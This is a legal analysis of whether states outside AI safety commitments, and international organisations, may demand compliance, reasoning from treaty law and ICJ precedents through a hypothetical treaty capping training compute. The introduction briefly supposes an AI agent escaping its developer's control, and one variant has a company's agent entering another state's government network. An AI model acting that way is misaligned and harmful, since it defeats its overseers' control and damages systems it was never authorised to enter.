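# The standing of non-party states and international bodies to demand compliance with AI safety commitments

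## The commitments, the outsiders and the kinds of demand

Governments and companies have promised, in various forms, to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safely. Some of the risk falls on countries that had no part in those promises. It is unsettled in public international law, the law that applies between states, whether these countries, or organisations like the United Nations, may object when someone breaks such a promise, and on what legal grounds. International courts have had few opportunities to rule on AI, so lawyers reason from older disputes about canals, genocide and colonial rule.

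A handful of states, chiefly the United States and China, host the companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Those states can inspect a developer, license it or shut it down. The problem is that other states mostly cannot, even though a model that helps someone write malicious code, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer network independently) that escapes its developer's control, can do damage in any country with an internet connection. Nine governments and nine companies acknowledged this in November 2026 in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl. They wrote that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". That statement describes where the risk lies but leaves open whether anyone outside the group of eighteen may hold its members to the rest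 of the text.

### Four kinds of commitment

A party is a state or organisation that has accepted a treaty as binding and for which the treaty is in force. Everyone else is a non-party, or outsider; the law of treaties uses the term "third State". People also use "outsider" more loosely for commitments that are not treaties. AI safety commitments come in four kinds: company pledges, joint government declarations, binding treaties and proposed treaties.

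The law is clearest for binding treaties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, drew up a Framework Convention on artificial intelligence and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Early signatories included the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and the European Union, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. The Convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council, and a government that signs but never ratifies remains a non-party. Governments elsewhere can join later, so some non-parties will have chosen not to join.

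The closest thing to a proposed treaty is a plan between the two leading AI powers. In September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency mechanism through which each country would notify the other of serious AI incidents. It was not yet operational by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a name for AI now in official American use). The two governments may write the mechanism into a treaty or settle for something looser. A treaty between them would leave some 190 states outside it. Nobody can complain about the breach of a proposal, but its drafters can still decide what outsiders will be able to do if the treaty is breached.

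Companies can sign a joint declaration that their home government has not signed. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Declaration, but the United States and China did not. The nine corporate signatories include three American companies, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. An outsider that wants one of those three to honor its commitments would naturally turn to the US government, which has the power to make the company comply, but could not cite a US signature.

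No state is a party to a company pledge. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged, according to Computer Weekly, to keep assessing the risks of their systems, to set thresholds for acceptable risk and to be more transparent. If one of them drops its thresholds, every government, including the company's own, is an outsider to the broken pledge.

### What an outsider might do

"Demanding compliance" can mean several things, and the law treats them differently. The mildest is protest, a formal statement that another state's conduct is wrong or should stop, which asserts no specific legal claim. Governments often criticise arrangements they do not belong to. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in the sector, VOA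 reported. She alleged no breach and claimed no right, and an answer to a reporter is less formal than a protest. A state generally needs no specific legal title to protest, but lawyers usually state that rule for two states that share the obligation in question, and an outsider does not share it.

Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful response, such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid. A state needs no standing to use it either, because it breaks no obligation by doing so. For example, a government may end voluntary aid to another state because of an AI training run, or without giving a reason. But if a treaty guarantees the other state access to the government's market, an embargo on that state's AI services would breach the treaty and need a stronger justification.

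A claimant needs a legal entitlement, or title, once it invokes responsibility, which means making a formal legal claim against a state for breach of an obligation, either directly or before a court. The usual guide is the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. They give the right to claim first to an injured state, meaning one to which the wrongdoer owed the obligation individually, or which the breach specially affects. Article 48 extends the right to some states that are not injured. Masahiko Asada's *Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law*, a proposal annexed to the Commission's 2025 report, describes the two situations in which this happens. In one, the wrongdoer owed the obligation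 to a group of states that includes the claimant, and the obligation protects a collective interest of the group. In the other, it owed the obligation to the international community as a whole, which lawyers call an obligation erga omnes ("towards all").

The basis of a state's standing also determines what it may ask for. An injured state can claim compensation for its own loss, while a state without an injury can ask the wrongdoer to stop, to promise not to repeat the breach, and to make reparation to whoever was harmed. The *Wimbledon* case of 1923 arose after Germany refused a ship passage through the Kiel Canal. France won damages because a French national bore the loss. Japan, which had no economic interest in the voyage, asked only for a declaration of the law. Both states were parties to the Treaty of Versailles, which had opened the canal.

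Suing is invocation before a court, so it requires everything a direct claim does, plus a court with the power to decide the case. Between states, that power depends on consent, so even a government with a strong claim may find no court that can hear it.

Countermeasures carry the most risk for the state that uses them. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that the law excuses because it responds to another state's breach. For example, a government might suspend an aviation treaty until the other side complies. The state must first call on the other state to comply and, except in urgent cases, announce the measure and offer to negotiate. It may not use force, the measure must be proportionate to the injury, and the state must end it once the other has met its obligations. If there was no breach, the state that took the countermeasure has itself acted unlawfully. This is a real risk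 with AI, because an outsider will often know of a training run only at second hand. Only injured states have a clear right to take countermeasures. For states that may claim only under Article 48, practice is limited and contested, and the Commission left the question open.

These steps are not strictly ordered from easy to hard. A countermeasure needs neither a court nor the target's consent, so an injured state that cannot find a court may be able to take countermeasures more easily than it can obtain a judgment.

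### Obligation, standing and jurisdiction

A legal claim can succeed only if there is a binding obligation, the state bringing the claim has standing (the entitlement to make a legal claim about that particular breach), and a court has jurisdiction (the power to decide the case). Meeting one of these conditions does not establish the others. Some cases before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague that hears disputes between states, have failed on just one of them.

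The ICJ removed *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* (2025) from its list because it manifestly lacked jurisdiction. Sudan had accused the Emirates of breaching the Genocide Convention by supporting a militia that was attacking the Masalit people of West Darfur. The Convention bound both states, and its Article IX sends disputes to the Court. But the Emirates had joined in 2005 with a reservation, a statement that excluded Article IX for itself, and no state had objected, including Sudan. The Court did not rule on whether the Emirates had done anything wrong. In its press release on the order, the ICJ (2025) stressed that states must comply with the Convention, and remain responsible for their breaches, whether or not they have accepted its jurisdiction.

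The importance of an obligation does not remove the need for consent to the Court's jurisdiction. In *East Timor* (1995), Portugal relied on the right of peoples to self-determination in a case against Australia. The ICJ agreed that this right has an erga omnes character, but said that the character of a norm and the rule of consent "are two different things". It declined to rule because a judgment would have required it to assess the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented.

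A case can also fail entirely for lack of standing. Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia, and in 1962 the Court found that it had jurisdiction. Four years later it dismissed the case, holding that the two claimants had no legal right or interest of their own in the matter. Lawyers criticised that judgment severely, and the Commission deliberately departed from it in Article 48. The Court's approach has also changed. Asada points to *Belgium v. Senegal* in 2012, on torture, and *The Gambia v. Myanmar* in 2022, on genocide, where the judges accepted the standing of states that had suffered no injury themselves. But Belgium and The Gambia were parties to the treaties they invoked, so a non-party would have a weaker claim to standing.

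A claim can succeed only if the commitment is legally binding. Suppose that two signatories of the Paris Declaration had both accepted the Court's jurisdiction over all their legal disputes. One could sue the other for ignoring the declaration, but it would lose if the signatories had never meant to bind themselves in law, even if it had a strong interest in the case and the judges were willing to hear it.

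### Three states and a training run

A hypothetical case shows how these questions apply to an AI commitment. States A and B conclude a binding treaty with two rules. Neither will allow a training run on its territory to use more than 10^27 operations, and each will report serious incidents to the other within 72 hours, including any run above the cap. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total is a common measure of the computing power used to train a model. State C is not a party to the treaty. A company in A then trains a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. A does not report the run, but C learns of it.

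The company has signed no treaty, so the breach is A's. A undertook to keep training runs under the cap and to report, and it did neither. A owed both duties to B individually, so B is an injured state and may bring a claim, take countermeasures, and sue if A has consented to a court. C may face the same danger from the model, but it does not gain these rights as a result, because nothing so far suggests that A owed the duties to C. Whether any court could hear C depends on what A has accepted in relation to C, which is separate from the treaty with B. C may only want to send A a note telling it to stop, or to halt its aid to A, and it may not need standing for either.

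In the first of two variants on these facts, the company's AI agent has also entered C's government network. C can now complain of its own injury, and it may not need the treaty between A and B if general international law already obliged A to take care that activities on its territory do not cause harm in C.

In the other variant there is no treaty, and the company has only announced publicly that it will stay below 10^27 operations and disclose serious incidents within 72 hours. B then becomes as much an outsider as C. Neither can bring the company before the ICJ, where only states can be parties to a case. Since A has promised nothing, a claim against A would have to rest on some duty of its own.

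International law offers five answers to C's question. The most restrictive is that only the parties to a commitment may demand its performance, so C has to leave the matter to B. The second is that an outsider can hold a right of its own under a commitment if the parties intended to give it one. The third is that states owe certain obligations to the international community as a whole, so every state has a legal interest in seeing them kept. The fourth is that a state needs no legal title to protest, so C may object even if it has no standing to make a claim. The fifth is that international organisations may be able to demand compliance where C cannot, within the powers their member states have given them.

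## The view that only the parties may demand performance

On this view, C has no standing to demand that A keep to the cap, because A made that promise only to B. C may be right that the training run was dangerous and that A broke its promise, but neither fact would give C a claim against A.

This view rests on Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty on how states make, apply and end treaties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Article 35 sets strict conditions for obligations. The parties must intend the treaty to bind the third state, and that state must accept the obligation expressly and in writing. A separate article sets looser conditions for rights. Lawyers know the general rule by the Latin maxim *pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt*, meaning that agreements neither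 harm nor benefit third parties. According to *Article 34*, a chapter in a commentary on the Convention, the maxim rests on the sovereignty and independence of states and is the negative side of the duty to keep treaties. A state must perform what it agreed to, and a treaty it never agreed to concerns only its parties. The chapter does not treat the maxim as absolute, however.

### Why consent might matter

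Suppose C has an AI company that trains a model with 5 × 10^27 operations. The treaty does not stop it, and because of Article 35, A and B could not have imposed their cap on C. If C could still demand that A obey the cap, it would benefit from A's restraint without having to restrain its own company. B limited its own companies in exchange for A's promise and can lift those limits if A's breach is serious enough, whereas C accepted no limits that it could lift in response.

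This argument is strong against a non-party state with an AI industry but weak against most actual non-parties. A country without a frontier developer has no training run to give up, so one can hardly accuse it of refusing to make that sacrifice, and it bears part of the risk whatever it does.

If every state could complain about a breach, including rivals with little interest in AI safety, negotiators would probably also promise less or use vaguer words. A state that signs a treaty with one partner knows who can complain, and roughly what about. Under the incident mechanism that Washington and Beijing have discussed, for example, each side might report an accident to the other more frankly if the report did not expose it to claims from 190 governments. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, but outsiders have reason to care about it, since a weaker treaty between the two leading AI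 powers would leave them less safe too.

The last worry is about pretexts for interference. The older law of state responsibility left a breach to the two states concerned, and "no one else had the right to interfere", as Clyde Eagleton wrote in 1950. Chow's *On Obligations Erga Omnes Partes* quotes him alongside later scholars who feared giving everyone that right. Krystyna Marek expected "mob justice", and Stephen McCaffrey thought it would be "an invitation to chaos". Both were writing about the gravest wrongs a state can commit, where the case for letting every state act is strongest, so their worry applies with more force to a cap on computing power. But the worry is mainly about sanctions and force, and a legal system could let outsiders complain while forbidding them to take countermeasures.

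### Domestic jurisdiction

A government that does not want to answer C can also object that the size of a training run on its own soil is an internal matter. Governments usually cite Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter, which bars the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. The article does not restrain member states. A separate customary rule forbids them from coercing one another on matters that a state may decide freely, but a letter from C's foreign ministry rarely amounts to coercion.

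An early dispute between Britain and France concerned how far the domestic area extends. Decrees of 8 November 1921 in Tunis and the French zone of Morocco gave French nationality to certain people born there, including some British subjects, who then faced French military service. When France refused arbitration, Britain took the matter to the Council of the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations. But the League's founding treaty, as quoted in Melbourne Law School's *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*, barred the Council from making a recommendation on a matter "solely within the domestic jurisdiction" of one side. In October 1922 the Council therefore asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the ICJ, whether this dispute was such a matter.

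In *Tunis and Morocco Nationality Decrees* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Britain's dispute over the decrees was not exclusively domestic. The headnote refers to the "relative nature" of exclusive domestic jurisdiction. The judges accepted that nationality was in principle each state's own concern, but they said that what counts as domestic changes as international relations develop, and that a state gives up some of its freedom when it undertakes obligations towards other states. The dispute was not exclusively domestic because assessing Britain's case required interpreting the treaties it relied on, whether or not Britain was right about them.

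A therefore cannot call training runs a purely internal matter after signing a treaty about them. That is certainly true against B, but it is less clear against C, because Britain was claiming rights of its own under the treaties it cited. A can no longer tell C that international law has nothing to do with the run, though it can still reply that it made its promise to B.

### South West Africa

The fullest judicial defence of the consent view is the International Court of Justice's 1966 judgment against Ethiopia and Liberia in *South West Africa (Ethiopia v. South Africa)*. After the First World War, the victors placed Germany's colonies under mandates instead of annexing them. Under each mandate, a state governed the territory on behalf of the League of Nations as a "sacred trust of civilization". South Africa held the mandate for South West Africa. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League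 members, accused it of breaching the mandate by practising apartheid there.

The Court sorted the clauses of the mandates into two groups. The first gave League members something for themselves, which in South West Africa meant only that their missionaries could enter and work. The second, which the Court called "conduct" provisions, concerned the inhabitants and the League's supervision. Liberia could have relied on the first group if South Africa had turned away its missionaries, but its complaint was about the inhabitants. The Court therefore asked whether each League member also had a right to insist on the conduct provisions.

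The Court found that individual League members had no right to demand that South Africa perform its obligations under the mandate. They were not parties to the mandate, because the League's Council had issued it as a resolution, without the usual treaty signatures and ratifications. The drafting history supported this conclusion. An early version would have let South Africa take other League members to court, but the Council removed this provision because it could not require states to appear in court without their consent. As non-parties, the members had only those rights that the texts "unequivocally conferred, directly or by a clearly necessary implication". The conduct provisions mentioned only the governing state and the League's organs, so the right to demand performance belonged to the League alone. Members could raise a mandate in the League's Assembly, and often did, but they could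 not make demands of South Africa in their own name.

The Court then reasoned that if each League member could have demanded performance, there would have been "some 40 or 50 independent centres of invigilatory rights" (rights of supervision), and South Africa might have received contradictory demands. Most members also lacked the direct advice of the expert commission that examined South Africa's annual reports. Defenders of the consent view can apply both points to AI almost unchanged. No developer could follow dozens of governments' differing readings of the term "serious incident", and inspectors under a treaty between states A and B would see training logs and hardware records that state C would never see.

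Ethiopia and Liberia had good replies. They pointed out that the mandate let League members bring "any dispute whatever" about its provisions before the Permanent Court. In 1962, as Chow recounts, the Court held by eight votes to seven that this gave members a legal interest in how South Africa treated the inhabitants. The 1966 majority answered that such a clause only lets states go to court over rights they already have. Ethiopia and Liberia also argued that all civilised nations have an interest in a sacred trust of civilisation. The Court agreed that this was "an interest, no doubt", but said it would become a legal interest only when some rule gave it legal form.

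Finally, they argued that members needed a right to sue because South Africa could block the Council's decisions on its own mandate, and nobody could otherwise have protected the inhabitants. The Court replied that this amounted to asking for an *actio popularis*, the right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest. Some national legal systems have such a right, but the Court said it was "not known to international law as it stands at present".

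The judgment is narrower than that phrase suggests. The Court required that "some text or instrument, or rule of law" clearly give the claimant the right it asserted, which a treaty clause or a customary rule could do. It did not require a material loss. The judgment's authority is also weak, because the fourteen judges split evenly and the president, Percy Spender, who had dissented in 1962, decided the case with his casting vote. Pakistan's delegate told the body now called AALCO, in which Asian and African states discuss international law, that his government was "thoroughly disappointed", though he admitted that he had not read the full text.

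This test for non-parties survives the later rulings that Asada cites, where the claimants were parties to the treaties they invoked. Under it, the only holder of the right disappeared when the League dissolved in 1946. The Court held that no principle of law gave the League's members a right they had lacked before, and that any need for a remedy was a political matter. If an AI treaty left all supervision to one body, and that body closed, outsiders would gain no right to demand compliance under this test.

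### Nicaragua and the pledge to an organisation

Twenty years later the ICJ considered a promise made outside a treaty. In July 1979 the junta about to take power in Nicaragua assured the Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body to which Nicaragua and the United States both belonged, that it would respect human rights. The junta's programme included free elections. In 1985 the US Congress found that the new government had broken "solemn commitments" to the Nicaraguan people, the United States and the OAS, and linked American support for the contras, the rebels fighting that government, to these breaches. Nicaragua had already sued the United States, which refused to take part in the main phase of the case.

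The International Court of Justice considered whether anything Nicaragua had done might justify American countermeasures. It said that a state's domestic policy is its own affair so long as it violates no international obligation. A state could bind itself even on how it holds elections, but the Court found no sign that Nicaragua had meant to do so, and called Nicaragua's promise about elections "an essentially political pledge".

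In paragraph 262, the Court then wrote that "even supposing" the pledge had been binding, the United States could not have insisted on "a commitment made not directly towards the United States, but towards the Organization". Only the OAS had the power to monitor it. The French version uses the verb *réclamer*, to claim or demand, so in both languages the sentence covers more than armed action.

Supporters of the consent view can rely on this passage. The United States was a member of the OAS, and if a member may not enforce a promise to its own organisation, a complete outsider has an even weaker claim to do so. But the passage is hypothetical, because the Court had already decided that there was no legal commitment to enforce. It also concerns countermeasures, and the sentences that follow concern force. A few paragraphs later the Court accepted that the United States "might form its own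 appraisal" of human rights in Nicaragua. Paragraph 262 is therefore good authority against an outsider trying to enforce a pledge, but much weaker authority against one sending a letter about it.

A further passage is likely to come up in any dispute over computing power. Congress had also complained that Nicaragua was building up its army. The Court replied that no rules limit a state's armaments except those the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise". A could say the same about training runs. It would then have to explain why C cannot rely on the limit A accepted towards B, and it would again answer that it owes that limit only to B.

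### How governments have answered

Governments raise the sovereignty objection far more often than courts rule on it, and they raise it against parties as well as non-parties. In 1929 Soviet and Chinese forces were fighting over a railway in Manchuria. Both countries had joined the Kellogg-Briand Pact, whose parties renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, joined by Britain and France, reminded both of their obligations. A press report of 3 December 1929, *Called to Order*, described this as the first action under the Pact. The United States was a party, so it had as much right to speak as any other state.

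The Soviet government rejected the note anyway. According to the newspaper summary *Soviet Amazed*, it replied that Soviet officials were already negotiating with the Chinese side, so the note was unjustifiable pressure and could not count as a friendly act. It said it was amazed to receive advice from a country that had chosen to have no official relations with it. The reply also denied that the Pact had made any state its guardian.

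Stimson asked other parties for support and got a mixed response. Mexico agreed to write to both governments, *Manchurian Dispute* reported, while the Netherlands would write only to China, because it had no relations with Moscow. By then Soviet and Chinese negotiators had signed a protocol on the railway, according to *Soviet on High Horse*, so the note may have made no difference. In a 1932 speech, which a German journal reprinted in *Dokumente zur Anwendung des Kelloggpaktes, insbesondere im chinesisch-japanischen Streitfall* (1933), Stimson called his government a leader in defending the Pact.

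The exchange does not show what rights non-parties have, because it involved only parties. Most of the Soviet answer was about timing and diplomatic recognition. Its only legal point was the one about guardians, which would also bar individual parties from demanding performance.

The dispute over Hong Kong is closer to C's situation. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised that the city would keep a high degree of autonomy, and its way of life, for fifty years after the handover in 1997. In May 2020, as China prepared a national security law for Hong Kong, Britain and three non-parties, the United States, Australia and Canada, issued a joint statement that the law conflicted with China's obligations under the Declaration. Chinese officials answered, as they had answered the G7 group of large economies the year before, that the Declaration gave no other country grounds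 to interfere in Hong Kong. Critics of China stressed that the two parties had registered the treaty with the United Nations, but registration publishes a treaty and does not add parties to it. The law took effect on 30 June 2020. The United States responded by sanctioning officials and ending the city's special trade treatment.

As a matter of treaty law, China had a sound argument against the three outsiders, but the argument may not have mattered, because China had given much the same answer to Britain, the other party. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the Declaration a historical document with no practical significance and said that Britain had no right to supervise the city. Britain declared in 2021 that China was in continuing breach, but it could not take China to court because the Declaration has no dispute clause and China does not accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction.

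China's case is weaker when it gives the same answer on the law of the sea. The United States has never joined the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but in July 2020 it declared most of China's claims in the South China Sea unlawful, relying on a 2016 arbitral award made under the Convention in a case between the Philippines and China. Chinese officials regularly reply that a country that refuses to join the Convention is in no position to lecture others about it. The United States responds that much of the Convention, including its rules on navigation, is also customary law, which applies to states whether they have joined or not. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention expressly allows for treaty rules to bind non-parties as customary law.

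China's objection is therefore sound only for rights and duties that come from the treaty alone. The United States cannot start an arbitration under the Convention, and the 2016 award binds only China and the Philippines. Neither side has changed its position. C's standing depends on whether any part of the treaty between A and B repeats a rule of customary law. A duty to warn others of imminent danger might repeat one, but a cap of 10^27 operations almost certainly does not, because the two states chose it for themselves.

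In the last case, the objectors won a dispute over the meaning of "participant State". Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was a political commitment, but Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed it and allowed any "participant State" to notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to perform. UN sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The United States announced in May 2018 that it was leaving the deal, but in August 2020 it sent a notification, arguing that the resolution listed it by name as a participant and contained no procedure for losing that status.

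Thirteen of the fifteen Council members opposed the move. Britain, France and Germany, all American allies, said that the United States had stopped being a participant when it left the deal. The Council's president declined to act on the notification. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but most other governments treated them as still lifted. The next US administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, used the same procedure. The sanctions returned the following month despite Russian and Chinese objections.

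This seems to fit the consent view, since only the states that had stayed in the deal could enforce it. But no court ruled on the point, and the American reading of the text was not absurd. Many Council members also wanted to save the deal, which gave them a reason to prefer the other reading. The dispute suggests that when a text names who may complain, governments will argue about the definition, and a state that has publicly left the agreement will find few supporters.

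### What the consent view leaves to C

C can still take steps that need no standing, such as asking A to stop or cutting voluntary aid. If its trade agreements permit, it can keep A's models out of its market. It can also offer A a separate treaty or apply to join the existing one. If it belongs to an international organisation that deals with AI, it can raise the run there, as League members did with the mandates. Under the consent view, C also keeps any claim for an injury of its own, as in the variant where the AI agent enters C's network.

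C cannot make a formal claim against A for breaking the cap or for failing to report the run, and it cannot use A's breach of the treaty to justify countermeasures. It depends on B to take those steps, and B may decide that a quarrel with A would do it too much harm. B may also waive its claim, or agree with A to raise the cap to 10^28 operations, and C has no say in either decision. If B has broken the cap itself, neither party is likely to complain about the other, and on this view no other state has the right to.

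## The view that an outsider can hold a right under a commitment

States can give an outsider a right of its own, and the outsider may then demand performance without waiting for B or anyone else to act. Lawyers who take this view agree that a treaty belongs to its parties, but they argue that a state free to make a promise is also free to decide who may hold it to that promise. C therefore has to show either that A meant to give it a right or that A made its commitment in a form the law treats as open to others.

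### A clause written for outsiders

Under Article 36 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a right arises for a third state if the parties to a treaty intend a provision to give it that right and the third state assents. The parties do not have to name the state, because they can give the right to a group of states it belongs to or to all states. The law presumes assent until the third state indicates otherwise, unless the treaty sets a different rule. This presumption was a compromise between drafters who thought that a right existed as soon as the parties intended it and drafters who thought that no state could acquire a right without accepting it.

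A state that uses such a right must comply with its conditions. Under the United Nations Charter, for example, a non-member state may bring its own dispute before the Security Council or the General Assembly only if it first accepts the Charter's duties of peaceful settlement for that dispute. An AI treaty could similarly let outsiders ask about a training run on condition that they keep the answer confidential.

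Under Article 37, the parties can change or withdraw a third state's right unless it is established that they meant to require that state's consent. By contrast, they normally need the third state's consent to change its obligations. If A and B had given C a right to receive incident reports, they could still take it away by amending their treaty, unless C could prove that they had meant to require its consent. B alone could not waive the right, however, because it would belong to C.

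It is hard to show that the parties intended to give an outsider a right, because treaties often benefit outsiders without giving them any rights. If the cap on training runs makes accidents less likely, C is safer, and so is everyone else, but A and B may have meant to give rights only to each other.

The Permanent Court of International Justice considered how to tell a benefit from a right in the *Free Zones* case of 1932. After the Napoleonic wars, the victorious powers moved the French customs line back behind the Jura mountains. This left the Pays de Gex, a French district next to Geneva, outside the French customs area, so goods could pass freely between the district and Geneva. A treaty of 1816 between Switzerland and the Kingdom of Sardinia created a similar zone in Savoy, which later became French. In the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, to which Switzerland was not a party, the parties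 declared these arrangements out of date and left France and Switzerland to agree on new ones. France argued that it could abolish the zones without Swiss consent because Switzerland had never had a right to them. It moved its customs posts to the border in 1923.

The Court rejected the French argument, mainly because it found that Switzerland was a party to the arrangement. The Swiss Diet, the assembly of the cantons, had formally accepted the powers' declaration in May 1815. The judges added that if Switzerland had been an outsider, its right would have depended on whether the powers intended to create one. An intention to create "an actual right" for a third state "cannot be lightly presumed", they wrote, but nothing prevents sovereign states from having it, and a court must look for it case by case.

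The judges inferred that Switzerland held a right largely from the history of the bargain. Switzerland had asked for the Gex zone as an alternative to receiving the territory itself, and the zone formed part of a general territorial settlement. The powers had also undertaken to obtain the Savoy zone from Sardinia as a counterpart. The judges could not see why Sardinia should have had to grant Switzerland a legal right if the French zone was only a favour. The Court ordered France to withdraw its customs line by the beginning of 1934.

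The passage on third states was unnecessary to the result because Switzerland turned out to be a party, but it has become the usual starting point, and Article 36 follows it closely. The judges were persuaded by evidence that Switzerland had negotiated for the zone and that, for about a century, other states had treated Switzerland as having a right. C would have neither kind of evidence if it had only learned about an AI treaty from news reports.

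### A settlement in the general interest

The Åland Islands lie between Sweden and Finland at the entrance to the Gulf of Bothnia. They belonged to Sweden until 1809 and then to Russia. *The Continued Validity of the Demilitarised and Neutralised Status* (Hannikainen, 1994) recounts how Britain and France imposed a demilitarisation convention on Russia after the Crimean War. The convention, dated 30 March 1856, barred Russia from fortifying the islands or keeping a military or naval base there. Sweden had asked the western powers for this but did not sign the convention.

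In 1920 Sweden and newly independent Finland disagreed over whether the Åland islanders could vote to join Sweden. The Council of the League of Nations asked three jurists whether this was a domestic matter for Finland and which obligations on demilitarisation still applied. Their answer on demilitarisation, in the League's *Report of the International Committee of Jurists* (1920), is the best precedent for an outsider that has no clause giving it a right to demand compliance.

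The jurists first rejected most of Sweden's claims. Sweden had argued that the convention created a servitude, a permanent burden on one piece of land for the benefit of another, like a right of way. The jurists replied that lawyers did not generally accept servitudes between states. They added that Swedish territory could hardly be the land that benefited, because neither the convention nor the peace treaty of the same date mentioned Sweden. For the same reason, they found that the signatories had not created a right for Sweden as a third party, so Sweden would have lost under the rule that later became Article 36.

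The jurists then considered whether Russia had merely given Britain and France an assurance that those two could waive. The convention's text alone supported that reading, but the jurists thought its history showed otherwise. In the preliminary peace terms, the allies had reserved a right to set further conditions in the interest of Europe, and the first they raised was the demilitarisation of Åland. The peace congress then annexed the convention to the general Treaty of Paris, over Russia's objection, which brought in powers that had not fought in the Baltic. From this the jurists concluded that the powers had meant to make European law. They added that since 1815 the powers had often tried to create "true objective law", with effects beyond the contracting parties.

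If the settlement was of this kind, no signatory could abolish it, either alone or with a few others. Finland, which had signed nothing in 1856, had taken over the islands with the restriction attached. According to an Aarhus University account of the finding, the convention bound whichever state possessed the islands. Sweden would have come under the same restriction if it had won them. Russia had fortified the islands during the war without objection from its allies, but this did not end the restriction. The jurists found it hard to accept that a breach tolerated by the other parties could destroy a convention. On that reasoning, B's silence about the training run would not end A's duty to observe the cap.

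Sweden's position followed from the same idea. It had no contractual right, but "as a Power directly interested" it could insist on compliance as long as the parties had not abrogated the provisions. In their conclusions, the jurists extended this to every interested state. Their French text uses the verb *réclamer*, which the International Court of Justice also used in 1986 about Nicaragua's pledge. The jurists thus allowed a non-party to insist on compliance, which the Court later denied even to a member of the Organization of American States. The two rulings are compatible if the powers of 1856 acted for Europe as a whole, while Nicaragua made its pledge to one organisation.

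The main objection is that the Vienna Convention contains no general rule of this kind. Humphrey Waldock, who led the International Law Commission's work on treaties, proposed one in 1964 for treaties that set up what lawyers call an objective regime. Some members feared that a few powerful states could use such a rule to legislate for all the others. The Commission dropped the proposal because it doubted that governments would accept it. It thought the law at the time went no further than allowing treaty clauses to give rights to all states and treaty rules to become customary law.

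The Commission set the question aside without ruling against objective regimes, so its omission does not prove the jurists wrong. But it leaves C with a theory that has few applications outside territory and waterways. The Åland opinion was advice from three experts, and it rested partly on the fact that Sweden had always claimed the right and the signatories had never contested it. The governments concerned also did not rely on the theory for long. In 1921 they concluded a new convention, which also neutralised the islands, and this time Sweden was a party.

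Like the 1856 settlement, an AI treaty between the two leading powers would deal with a strategic danger that reaches far beyond its signatories, and other governments would arrange their own security around it. But a cap on training runs, unlike the rule on Åland, does not attach to a place that changes hands. The need to bind successive owners of Åland is much of the reason for treating that rule as a status rather than a bargain.

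### A promise to the world

A state can also bind itself without any treaty. In the early 1970s France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. Australia and New Zealand each sued in May 1973, and France refused to appear. While the cases were pending, French officials began saying that the tests would stop. The ICJ (1974) judgment in Australia's case sets out their statements in order.

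On 8 June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would "be in a position" to move to underground tests once that summer's series was over. Two days later the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". On 25 July the president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, said at a press conference, without that qualification, that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. The defence minister was more cautious on 16 August, saying on television that the government had done its best to make sure they would be the last. On 25 September the foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France had taken steps to begin testing underground the following year. On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When a questioner pointed out that he had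 left out the embassy's qualification, he confirmed that he had.

Australia did not regard this as a promise. Its attorney-general told the Senate on 26 September that the foreign minister's words fell "far short of an undertaking" and that France was keeping its right to test in the atmosphere. The judges answered that they had to decide for themselves what France had intended, and that they were not bound by the opinion of a state that was not a party to the text.

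The judges held that a public statement, oral or written, creates a legal obligation if the state making it intends to be bound. The statement needs no promise in return, acceptance or reply, because requiring any of these would contradict the idea of a unilateral act. A court should read such a statement narrowly because it limits the state's own freedom. The judges compared the rule with the duty to keep treaties and based both on good faith.

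The judges then applied this to France. The president spoke for the state by virtue of his office, and the judges read his statements and those of his ministers as a whole. The officials had spoken publicly to the world at large, and they had to assume that other states might rely on their words. France had insisted throughout that its tests were lawful and that no rule required it to stop them, but the Court held that this made no difference to the promise. It also found that France had not reserved an arbitrary power to change its mind.

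The ICJ said that "interested States" may rely on such a promise and are "entitled to require that the obligation thus created be respected". This comes close to answering C's question, but the judges did not explain what interest a state must have. On the broad reading, any state could demand performance because France owed its promise to the whole international community, while the narrow reading would require the claimant to have a stake of its own. The Court did not need to choose, because Australia had complained of fallout on its territory and so qualified under either reading. The difference may be small for a powerful AI model that could do damage anywhere, since nearly every government can point to some stake.

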